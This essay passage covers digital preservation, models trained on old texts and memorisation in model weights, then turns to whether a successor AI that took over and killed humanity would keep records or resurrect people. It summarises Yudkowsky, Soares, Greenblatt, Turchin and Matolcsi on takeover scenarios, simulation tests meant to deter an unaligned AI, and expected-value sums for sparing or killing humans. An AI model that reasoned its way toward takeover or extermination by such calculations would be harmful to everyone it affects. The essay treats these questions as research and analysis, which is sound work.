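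Nearly everything on the Domesday discs was recovered, though people often tell the story as a warning. AI is now good at decoding data of this kind, so a successor could probably have finished that part in minutes. It would have had more trouble with the discs and hardware. The player's spindle was wearing down the discs, and the rescuers valued a working original system because they could check their version against it. They concluded that almost anything is possible "provided that you don't leave it too late".

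The rescued version also needed preserving. The National Archives' *Data from BBC Domesday Project* records that the BBC put the survey online in May 2011 and that archivists saved a snapshot of the website eight months later. Volunteers at Domesday86 have since captured the signal from several sets of discs. Where they have more than one copy, software can take the middle value at each point, which removes errors from scratches that most copies don't share. The work was timely, because the discs are now starting to deteriorate, according to the Centre for Computing History's *The BBC Domesday System*.

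### Vanishing pages and backup copies

Most of what people publish now goes on the web, where it may not last long. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) checked nearly a million pages collected between 2013 and 2023 and found that a quarter were gone by October 2023. The loss was 38 percent for pages from 2013 and already about a fifth for pages from 2021. If pages kept disappearing at the rate of those first two years, two-thirds would be gone within ten years rather than 38 percent, so pages that survive their early years seem more likely to last.

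Posts on social media disappear faster. Pew Research Center also followed nearly 5 million tweets from the spring of 2023, and 18 percent were no longer public by mid-June. Half of those disappeared within six days. Losses varied widely by language, with more than 40 percent of tweets in Turkish and Arabic vanishing.

These figures partly overstate the loss. Pew took its sample from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so the archive had captured the missing pages at least once. The Internet Archive, a library in San Francisco that also saves web pages, passed a trillion saved pages in October 2025. But the sample leaves out any page that Common Crawl never visited, and Pew counted a page as accessible even if someone had replaced everything on it.

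Extra copies help much more if someone replaces the ones that fail. Suppose a record exists in three copies, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year. If nobody replaces them, the chance that the record lasts a thousand years is about 1 in 7,700. If a machine replaces every failed copy within the year, that chance rises to about 99.9 percent, because the record is lost only if all three copies fail in the same year.

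That calculation assumes the copies fail independently. In 2019 the social network MySpace admitted it had lost twelve years of its users' music, perhaps 50 million songs, while moving servers. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. If trillions of copies of an AI were scattered across space, no fire could destroy them all. But they might all follow the same policy about what to keep, and if that policy called for deleting old holiday photographs to save room, every copy would delete them.

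### Glass, film and the Moon

Most large archives use magnetic tape, which makers expect to last about 30 years, but some storage is meant to last without replacement. Microsoft's Project Silica uses very short laser pulses to make tiny marks inside glass. Its researchers reported in *Nature* in 2026 that a square of glass 12 centimetres across and 2 millimetres thick can hold 4.8 terabytes, and that marks in a cheaper type of glass should last more than 10,000 years. At that density, all the text used to train a large language model would fit in a shoebox. To read the glass, a successor would need a good microscope, a camera and software to turn the images back into data.

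Nobody has waited 10,000 years to check, so engineers heat samples and extrapolate. Many kinds of chemical decay follow a rule in which the lifetime t depends on the absolute temperature T:

$$t=A\,e^{E/(kT)}$$

Here k is a constant of nature, while A and E depend on the material. Suppose a film lasts one week at 90 °C and eight weeks at 70 °C. The formula predicts that it will last about 96 years at 20 °C. If it had lasted ten weeks at 70 °C, the prediction would be 240 years. Small errors in a short, hot test become large errors in the estimate. The test also covers only decay that heat speeds up, not damage from events such as a roof collapse.

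The Arctic World Archive, in a disused coal mine on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen, stores data as dense patterns of dots on photographic film. In 2020 the software company GitHub deposited 21 terabytes of computer code there on 186 reels. The film is expected to last 500 to 1,000 years in the cold. A successor would need a light, a magnifier or scanner, and a computer to read it, and the reels include instructions in ordinary print. The archive relies partly on the ground staying frozen, but in 2016 warm weather sent water into the entrance tunnel of the nearby seed vault.

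The Arch Mission Foundation, an American charity, has sent libraries to the Moon. Its first, some 30 million pages on thin nickel discs, was aboard an Israeli lander that crashed in 2019, and nobody knows what condition it is in. The top discs carry tiny pictures of pages that a finder could read with a microscope, including an explanation of how to decode the rest. This design is sensible because a finder could start reading without a computer. The foundation hopes its discs will last for millions or billions of years, though no test can confirm that they will.

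### If nobody maintains anything

The participant who took comfort in an AI's memory was more worried about an AI that could kill everyone but was too stupid to keep itself running. Any later mind, whether it evolved on Earth or came from elsewhere, would then have to start with whatever remained in the ground.

*The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank, asks whether we could tell if an industrial civilization had existed on Earth many millions of years ago. Schmidt and Frank didn't think one had, and took the name from a race of intelligent reptiles in *Doctor Who*. To answer the question, they worked out what our own civilization would leave in the rocks. They expect a sudden change in the chemistry of sediments that would be clear but would resemble known natural events in many respects. Volcanoes may have caused a similar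 change about 56 million years ago, when the climate warmed quickly.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect other civilizations, reports that artefacts or fossils more than about 4 million years old are unlikely to turn up, because weather and moving continents destroy them, and that all the pollution of the industrial age would fit into a centimetre of sediment. Plastics might reveal that we existed, as might long-lived radioactive elements that hardly occur in nature. A geologist could infer from these that somebody made plastics, but not what anyone used them for.

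The nickel discs might last longer, since the Moon has no rain and its rocks wear away by only about a millimetre in a million years. But the finder would have no reason to look there unless something on Earth suggested it, and would then face the same problems that have kept Linear A undeciphered.

### What the record never held

Even a perfect archive contains only what someone put into it. In 2020 Pratik Joshi and colleagues sorted nearly 2,500 of the world's languages by how much digital material was available, and found that 88 percent, spoken by about 1.2 billion people, had almost none. Coverage has improved for some languages. In 2023 Meta released speech technology for more than 1,000 of them, built largely from readings of the New Testament, with about 32 hours of audio per language. A successor could learn a lot of grammar from those readings, as it could from the Bible that John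 Eliot translated for the Wampanoag, but much less about everyday speech, such as how people flirt or tell a child to hurry up.

Much of the stored record of private life is encrypted. Billions of people send messages through services that encrypt them so that the company's servers never hold a readable version. An encrypted message still contains all its information, unlike a burned letter, but a strong modern cipher has 2^256 possible keys. A machine that tried 10^30 of them every second would need around 10^39 years on average to find the right one. A successor could read the messages only if it discovered a flaw in the cipher, got the key another way, or found an unlocked phone.

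Digital records capture little of touch or smell. Sound and pictures have had standard formats for decades, but smell has no widely used one. A chemist could identify the molecules in a bakery's air, though few bakeries have been sampled this way. A video of a baker shows how her hands move, but not how hard she presses or when the dough starts to resist. Robotics companies now record household tasks with cameras and sensor gloves, so records of touch may improve for common skills, but the companies have less reason to record rare ones.

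### Models trained only on old writing

A successor trained on our texts might pick up our outlook as well as our facts. Researchers can test this on a small scale by training a language model only on writing from before a certain date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe one of the largest such models, Talkie-1930, in *Introducing talkie*. It learned from 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English published before 1931. To make it conversational without using modern chats, they first trained it on material such as etiquette manuals and letter-writing guides.

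Talkie does reproduce some of the period's style and outlook. The historian Benjamin Breen, who tried it before its release, found that its verse resembled what people printed at the time more than a modern chatbot's did. When he asked about the distant future, it wrote about Heaven and the end of earthly things. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either Talkie or a modern model and then guess its moral judgments. Those who talked to Talkie became less inclined to think that people used to be more moral. Its views were evidently different enough from modern ones to change minds, but Yakura and colleagues stress that the experiment can't establish what people in 1930 believed.

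A model trained on a century of print doesn't answer like a person from any single year, even 1930, and its answers reflect the kinds of people who were published. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, Breen reports asking 100 copies what year it was. The median answer was about 1860, and one reply to another question named James Buchanan as the current American president. When he asked 70 copies who they were, they overwhelmingly described themselves as male, often living in London, with occupations such as physician or gentleman.

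Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested such models by asking about notable events from before each model's cutoff. A correct answer needed the right year and some correct detail. Talkie managed this for 34.5 percent of the events, and their own smaller model, TypewriterLM, for 6.2 percent. Their corpus came almost entirely from Harvard's library, so even its English is mostly American and British. English also has far more old text than most languages. Polish has a rich literature, and *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a similar project for that language, gathered 3.1 billion words from before 1918.

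Bad scans explain some of Talkie's weakness. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30 percent as efficiently from ordinary machine transcriptions as from human ones, although simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. Modern AI transcribes the pages more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts. The builders also failed to keep every later document out of the training data, so Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

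*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of period writing. The researchers took 187 texts from 1831 to 1930 and asked models to write as particular kinds of authors. For instance, a model must explain how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. The real author replied that Indians had led the way before Macaulay wrote anything. A judging model compares each answer with the real passage and with several imitations. The scale is set so that genuine passages, held back as a check, average 90.

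| Model | Writing as a period author | Factual and reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| Talkie-1930 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 71.4 | 96.1 |

GPT-4o, from 2024, was worse at period writing than Talkie, which had read almost nothing modern, but the two newer GPT models did far better. These newer models are much larger than Talkie and can reason about what a nationalist in 1922 would have wanted to say, which seems to matter more than not knowing about later events. This is encouraging for a successor, which would also be studying the period from outside it. Talkie did better on a different measure, how much probability a model gives to the genuine answers.

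The best models still exaggerate period style, putting *thee* and *thou* where nobody would have used them and making female characters too pious. But when Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own poor answers beside the real ones, the models rejected their own 71 to 84 percent of the time. Scores rose by more than 45 points in two years, so a successor would probably write convincing Victorian prose. An imitation can be checked only if the people imitated left prose to compare it with, though. Underwood and colleagues say that testing a model of people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would be very difficult.

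### What a model's weights retain

A trained successor does not necessarily contain our record, because its weights are separate from the text it learned from. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model can run on its weights alone, even after someone has deleted the text.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much weights can store. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so a model could predict them better than chance only by memorising them. They added more strings until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They also mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that learned from 15 trillion tokens. Together these figures give

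$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}{8\times10^{9}\times 3.6\ \text{bits}}\approx 520\ \text{tokens per bit}$$

That is roughly one yes-or-no answer for each page of text. The figure depends on the method, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a different set-up. But the model's file is about 32 gigabytes, so even if every bit of it stored text, it would hold only one bit for every 59 tokens. By the data processing inequality, no method of questioning the model could recover the rest. If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter still held for a larger model with a trillion parameters, that model would store one bit for every four tokens of the same text, which is probably still less than the text contains.

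Models memorise some books much more fully than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave models about 50 tokens from a book and calculated how likely they were to produce the next 50 exactly. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised about 0.6 percent of random passages from a large book collection. It had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first *Harry Potter*, and could write out *Harry Potter* almost word for word from its opening words, but it had memorised less than half a percent of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey. As a control, the researchers tested books published after the model's training and found no memorised text except copyright notices and famous quotations.

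As with medieval tales, the books that people copied most have the best chance of surviving in a model's weights, but they are also the ones that least need saving. Morris and colleagues found that once a model's capacity is full, it stores fewer particulars and learns more general patterns. It would preserve the rules of English very well but retain little of an ordinary person's letters.

A successor with only the weights, and no other records to check them against, would also struggle to tell which of a model's statements were recalled from its training data and which were invented. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three models write roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles without looking anything up. Of the GPT-5-mini claims they checked against Wikipedia and the web, they confirmed 68.4 percent, found 1.2 percent to be false, and could neither confirm nor refute 30.5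 percent. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a later paper on the same project, says the unresolved claims may be rare knowledge or plausible invention, and that the evidence isn't enough to tell which.

The obvious remedy is to keep the text as well, which would take a successor almost no effort. But its makers might not leave it the text, because training data can contain pirated books and American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies. Cooper and colleagues point out that such an order could even cover a model.

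A model's weights could help a successor identify which surviving documents the model was trained on. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared a model's weights before and after a round of training and searched a public collection for documents that would explain the change. When they trained a model on the news stories they had selected, it sorted news by topic with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for stories chosen at random and 88 percent for the real training data. Because the method chooses among existing documents, it might show that a model had been trained on a certain diary if a copy survived, but it couldn't reconstruct the text of a lost one.

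## Whether a successor would restore humanity, and whether a record would keep its value

A successor mind could inherit a good archive and be able to rebuild much of what the archive left out, but have no reason to do so. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, and Chakrabarti (2025), in *Epistle to the Successor*, try to supply reasons by addressing arguments directly to an AI that might one day be able to kill everyone. Both hope the AI will encounter these arguments in its training data. Turchin estimates a chance of about 1 percent that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer.

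Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who predict in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI would kill humanity, respond to hopes of this kind in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to the book. They argue that people start from a pleasant outcome and then invent reasons an AI would want it, without considering the far larger number of other things it might want. Almost any preference, they say, would be better satisfied by something other than happy, free people.

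That is a good reason to distrust long lists of arguments for one outcome. But if keeping humans alive takes almost no resources, a single weak motive might be enough. Most of the proposed motives are reasons to spare living people, and only some would also lead a successor to bring people back.

### A curious successor

Elon Musk expects a curious AI to keep humans because they are interesting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that an AI could learn without feeling curious, much as chess programs win without wanting to. If it did value interesting things, it could use our matter and energy to make things that interested it more, such as other minds.

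This reply works better against keeping people than against keeping records, because a record takes up very little matter. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI might keep a record, perhaps by preserving human brains "in amber" or storing a file of how our atoms were arranged, but they don't think this sounds like a great outcome.

Curiosity could also lead a successor to restore people as research subjects. Turchin suggests that an AI might simulate human history to estimate how often civilizations produce AIs like itself, and use that to predict what kinds of alien AI it might meet in space. Chakrabarti similarly suggests that a successor could study humanity to learn how evolved species behave in groups.

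A successor that restored people in simulations to learn how often civilizations start nuclear wars would have to let some of the simulated civilizations start them. The restored people would live through their century as many times as the successor needed for its statistics, and it would have no further use for them once it had its answer. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that an AI might occasionally run copies of humans in a controlled setting, and they expect most such outcomes to be unhappy.

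### What it would cost

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt thinks that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. Turchin estimates the material needed, allowing 10 tonnes of space station for each person.

| What the successor keeps | Estimated cost | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic damage | Less than a billionth of all the resources it will ever reach | Redwood Research |
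| Everyone alive, in space stations | Less than a hundred-billionth of the easily available matter in the solar system | Turchin |
| Everyone alive, as digital copies of their brains | Perhaps a trillionth of all the resources it will ever reach | Redwood Research |
| Information about people | A few milligrams of storage | Turchin |

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in the comments on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* A trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year. Christiano pointed out that people would happily spend more than that on many minor goals, including treating fictional characters well.

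Soares's post is about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. Such an AI would take the energy in both the Sun and living things, since nothing would make it choose between them. It would also have a reason to get rid of people who might build a rival AI. Soares believes making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as making it share human values fully. In the comments, he calls it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation. He compares this to people who preserve nature but alter it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

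Greenblatt is more hopeful. He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85 percent, and the chance of extinction after a hostile takeover at about 25 percent. He describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative, and no one has data to settle the question. He points out that people and organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities, even when doing so would take little effort, and that an AI might not either.

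The low resource requirements offer limited reassurance to anyone hoping to be restored, because a mind with only a faint wish to preserve humanity would probably choose whatever satisfied that wish with the fewest resources. By Turchin's figures, housing people takes more than 10^19 times as much material as storing information about them. The successor might keep the few milligrams that hold the information and never use them to restore anyone.

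If a successor did restore people, Soares's worry about improved imitations would apply more strongly. Living people can object when someone tries to improve them, but a successor working from records would decide which people to make, and might well leave out the ones who objected.

### The possibility of a test

An AI that had just taken over couldn't be sure that its world was real. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) proposes that if humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through space, it should run many realistic simulations of societies on the verge of creating AI. If a simulated AI takes over but promises to leave the humans alone, and alters itself so that it can't break the promise, the people running the simulation would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. An AI that took over in the real world would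 then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations.

Suppose the AI cares only about how many planets it gets, and thinks it is in such a test with probability p. Sparing humanity earns it ten planets if the test is real and costs it the Earth if there is no test. On average it gains

$$10p-(1-p)=11p-1$$

which is positive if p is more than 1/11, or about 9 percent.

Matolcsi would also give two planets to an AI that killed everyone physically but kept scans of their brains running in a virtual world, provided the copies were conscious. Running the scans takes almost no resources, so the AI would gain about 2p. Leaving people alive is better for the AI only if 11p − 1 is greater than 2p, which means p must be more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. Matolcsi made the reward for scans small because he wants people to stay physically alive, but an AI that put the chance of a test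 at 5 percent would still do best to scan everyone and take the Earth.

Matolcsi quotes several objections from Soares, who sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward kindness to humans. Soares also doubts that humanity would have enough to offer in return. In one version of the proposal, people in parallel worlds where humanity succeeded give up resources on behalf of the worlds where it failed. If success would have taken 75 lucky coin tosses, there would be about 4 × 10^22 failures for each success, and Soares calculates that the lucky worlds would struggle to buy back even a single star. Matolcsi thinks success is much more likely than that, but neither can show what the odds are.

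The proposal does little for people who are already dead. It rewards a promise the AI makes early, before it is clever enough to find out whether the test is real. Matolcsi would also reduce the reward for every person killed, so a successor that had wiped out humanity long ago would already have failed the test.

### Selling the record

Turchin suggests that a successor with no use for humans could still keep information about them to trade with alien AIs. In the comments under his post, Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly save our brain states and sell them to aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a sale the most plausible story they know in which humanity goes on living after AI. In the If Anyone Builds It supplement, distant aliens buy a copy of Earth's record and run digital humans for their own purposes. The humans in this "alien zoo" can then debate whether everyone really died,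 but Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider it a happy ending.

The possibility of a buyer gives a successor a better reason to keep a record than curiosity does, because the successor only has to expect that one may turn up. What happens to the people in the record would depend on the buyer. A commenter on Redwood Research's post argues that general kindness in aliens wouldn't be enough, and that they would have to be sad that humans in particular no longer existed, in a way that a trillion other happy beings couldn't make up for.

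A buyer would also want to know that the record was genuine. A successor could fill the gaps with plausible people, or invent the whole species, and a buyer who had never met a human could hardly tell. Earth's old broadcasts might provide an independent check. Chakrabarti mentions that aliens could have picked up our signals and might use them to work out whether the humans they met were survivors of an older civilization that the AI had exterminated. Aliens could also compare the record with any broadcasts they had received, though these would contain little about most private lives.

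### Keeping people or resurrecting them

Chakrabarti also argues that a successor that eliminated humanity might later find a use for it and have to resurrect it, which would take a lot of resources. Keeping people alive takes resources too, but perhaps fewer. The resurrected humans would also be less willing to trust the successor that had killed them. Chakrabarti asks a successor still determined to eliminate humanity to at least make sure first that it has the technical ability to restore the Earth as it was.

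The argument becomes stronger if recovery is imperfect. Let q be the chance that the successor will want humans later, and V what the original humanity would then be worth to it. Keeping people costs K and resurrecting them costs R. A resurrected humanity would supply only a fraction f of what the successor wanted. Keeping people is then worth qV − K, and killing them with the option of resurrection is worth q(fV − R), so the successor should keep them if

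$$K< q\,[\,R+(1-f)V\,]$$

Suppose keeping people alive takes 1 unit of resources, resurrecting them takes 5, the originals would be worth 100 units if the successor wanted them, and the chance that it will want them is 10 percent. If recovery is perfect, the expected loss from killing everyone is 0.5 units (10 percent of 5), so the successor does better to kill them and resurrect them if necessary. If resurrection would bring back only 60 percent of what it wanted, the expected loss rises to 4.5 units (10 percent of 45, which is 5 for resurrection plus 40 in lost value), and the successor should keep them alive.

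A curious successor would therefore have a reason to keep the originals, since Linear A and rongorongo have not been deciphered and a huge number of possible minds would fit one person's records. An indifferent successor would have no such reason, because for it V is zero.

The successor could recover more if it recorded people before killing them. Turchin asks an AI that must kill humanity to do it reversibly, by freezing people's brains or at least scanning them. A thorough scan would preserve far more than graves and hard drives do, which would weaken the case for waiting. But neuroscientists disagree about whether anyone could read memories from even a perfectly preserved brain. A successor also might not know what it needed to record, just as the makers of Fogbank didn't know that an impurity mattered. If it is unsure, it can scan and kill people later, but once they are dead it can't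 go back for something the scan missed.

If humanity is already dead, poor prospects of recovery have the opposite effect, because resurrection is worth the trouble only if fV is greater than R, and a low f makes that less likely. In the example, the successor would still resurrect people at 60 percent, but not at 4 percent. So evidence that recovery would be poor gives a curious successor a reason to spare us, but it should also lower our hopes of restoration if the successor doesn't spare us.

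### Passing human value to artificial heirs

A record, or an AI that learned from us, might matter even if nobody is restored. Lavazza and Vilaça argue in *Human Extinction and AI* (2024) that artificial heirs could keep part of the value that extinction would otherwise destroy.

They start from the claim that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, meaning value that doesn't depend on usefulness. They draw on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argues that if nothing beyond Earth has such value, life here matters on a cosmic scale, and its end might be the end of value in the universe. They infer that if humanity can't prevent its extinction, it should try to pass on as much of this value as possible.

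Lavazza and Vilaça imagine a slow disaster, such as runaway climate change, that leaves time to build robots. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, a mother wants a robot to learn to impersonate her gravely ill daughter. Real robots might similarly learn a person's voice, habits and affections by watching that person, and receive their memories as stories, pictures and sounds. People would be unlikely to agree on whom to copy or which traits to keep, so Lavazza and Vilaça would let an algorithm choose.

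Lavazza and Vilaça believe the robots would have some value even if they were not conscious, because they could behave morally and extend knowledge. The robots might also restart life from chemicals and speed up its evolution until creatures like us appeared. Those creatures would be conscious, but their only connection with anyone alive today would be whatever the robots chose to give them.

Lavazza and Vilaça also consider an AI that destroys humanity instead of saving it. They write that this "super-successor" would "certainly incorporate much of what humans have been and done", since humans would have created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had descendants, some good and some bad.

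By their own definition, a thing has intrinsic value solely because of its own nature, so an heir can't inherit that value. A conscious robot has value because it is conscious, and would have just as much if it had never heard of us. If the robot isn't conscious, a copy of a person's memories doesn't give it what made her valuable. In either case, the survival of a successor doesn't restore the people who died.

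### Erler's objections and the reply

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, treats the plan as an insurance policy and concludes that it wouldn't work after an AI disaster. A hostile superintelligence would probably want the computers that the heirs ran on. If the heirs could stop it from taking those computers, they should also be able to stop it from killing humanity. And if the heirs could exist only with the hostile AI's permission, nobody could rely on them as insurance.

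Erler doesn't think a hostile AI would be much of an heir, because he sees little reason to expect it to have the qualities that Lavazza and Vilaça want in a successor. In the usual scenarios, someone builds an AI as a tool and it pursues its goal in an unintended way, for example by giving everyone cancer in order to find a cure quickly.

Erler's other objection concerns consciousness. Some philosophers hold that a person survives as long as her memories, beliefs and intentions continue in the right way. If an unconscious machine could have these, she might in principle survive as that machine. Erler compares this to living many extra years as a sleepwalker. You might become a superb pianist or finish a great novel, but you would never be aware of any of it, and no conscious being would ever hear or read the result. He thinks few people would choose this, and he doubts that a whole world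 of unconscious machines would have much value. He would be much more comfortable with conscious heirs.

In their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça say that people could try to prevent extinction and prepare heirs at the same time, and that an AI built to save us could also go wrong. They concede that a "zombie" AI, which merely carries out orders, would not preserve the value humans have. They hope instead for heirs that look after the human heritage and create new forms of life that can become conscious. They also suggest hybrids of computers and lab-grown brain tissue.

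The reply makes the original plan more plausible, but it doesn't help in the case of a hostile super-successor. Training on human text gives an AI information about us, but that doesn't mean the AI is conscious or cares about anything we cared about.

### Value in works and knowledge

How much of humanity's value an archive could save depends on what that value was. On one view, it lies in what people made and discovered, such as proofs, symphonies, bridges and poems. An archive would then preserve much of it, and the losses would be works that nobody recorded, such as most of the Rapa Nui chants. Simulated or restored people would matter, on this view, mainly because they might create more.

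This view has trouble with works that nobody will ever read. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that no one could ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and argued that it would be better for the beautiful one to exist. By 1912 he had come to think that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some consciousness.

The Herculaneum scrolls lay charred and unread for almost two thousand years, and most people would probably say that something good happened when scholars read them. Reading them would have added nothing if all their value lay in the text. If much of a record's value depends on its being read, an archive needs a reader who can appreciate it, and an unconscious successor that searched it for useful facts might not count as one.

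An achievement is also more than its product. A successor that proved all our theorems again would have the mathematics, but not the history of particular people struggling with a problem and solving it. That history remains true even if every record of it disappears, so an archive only lets someone know about the achievement and doesn't keep it in existence.

### Practices that need a future

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler puts more weight on what people will do after us. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine living out a normal life, knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He also considers a scenario from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but no more children are born. He expects many people would lose interest in much of what they now do in either case. Cancer research would seem pointless,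 and perhaps writing history or composing music would too.

Scheffler connects this with traditions. Someone who takes part in a tradition sees herself as looking after something that she received from others and that others will take over. She counts on a future in which people can carry it on. An archive may preserve every song and rule, but on this view it can't provide that future.

Scheffler's thought experiments show something about what living people care about, but they don't prove that a practice has no value once everyone who cared about it is dead. His conjecture also doesn't specify who has to carry a tradition on. Machines might well continue mathematics, and a human mathematician could reasonably be glad that someone would finish her work. It is harder to see what it would mean for machines to continue weddings or lullabies. A simulation that replayed a wedding exactly would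 be closer to a recording than to a living custom. It would be more like a real wedding if the simulated guests were conscious and could change the ceremony.

A restored population could take up old practices again. People reviving the language palawa kani are doing this, but they also inherited families, memories and a wish to speak it. Children whom machines had raised from frozen embryos would learn the practices from their keepers, and might be no more interested in church choirs or cricket than many children are now. The successor could let them give up the practices, which might then disappear again, or make them continue, in which case the children would be performing for the successor and the tradition would hardly be theirs.

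### The people who died

The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen, a lifelong socialist, defended a different kind of attachment in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). He argued that we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist, even when we could replace them with something somewhat better. If only the amount of value mattered, a museum should burn a fine painting whenever that would get it a slightly finer one. Cohen thought we value the particular painting, not just the amount of value it holds. He did not want to keep everything, and he did not defend injustice.

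He also described things that matter because of their place in someone's life. He had owned the same eraser since his first years as a lecturer, and it had worn almost round. He would have hated to lose it, even if someone had replaced it with another of exactly the same shape.

Cohen's argument covers institutions and works of art as well as people, but it is most persuasive about people. It answers successionists who would accept human extinction for the sake of something better, because on his view a better replacement doesn't by itself justify destroying what already exists. It also gives a successor much more reason to spare us than to make new humans later, since a new population wouldn't be the old one restored, however closely it resembled the people who had died. Once the new humans existed, though, they would have the same claim to be kept, and the successor couldn't justify discarding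 them if they came out wrong.

If the value lies in particular lives, an archive saves none of it, though a good one would show who had died. A simulation helps only if it continues the same person, and philosophers disagree about whether any copy could. Erler calls extinction "benign" if humanity disappears but the individuals survive by becoming something else, and calls the ordinary kind "malignant". Consent matters too. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, counts someone as dead if an AI scans and uploads her against her considered wishes.

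Even a perfect restoration would leave a loss. Suppose an AI kills a woman at forty, and ten thousand years later a successor makes a perfect copy of her. If the copy is someone else, the woman has still lost the rest of her life, and the successor has done nothing for her. If the copy is her, she gets to live again, but she doesn't get back the life that was interrupted. She had a six-year-old daughter, whom the successor could also bring back if the record held enough information about her.
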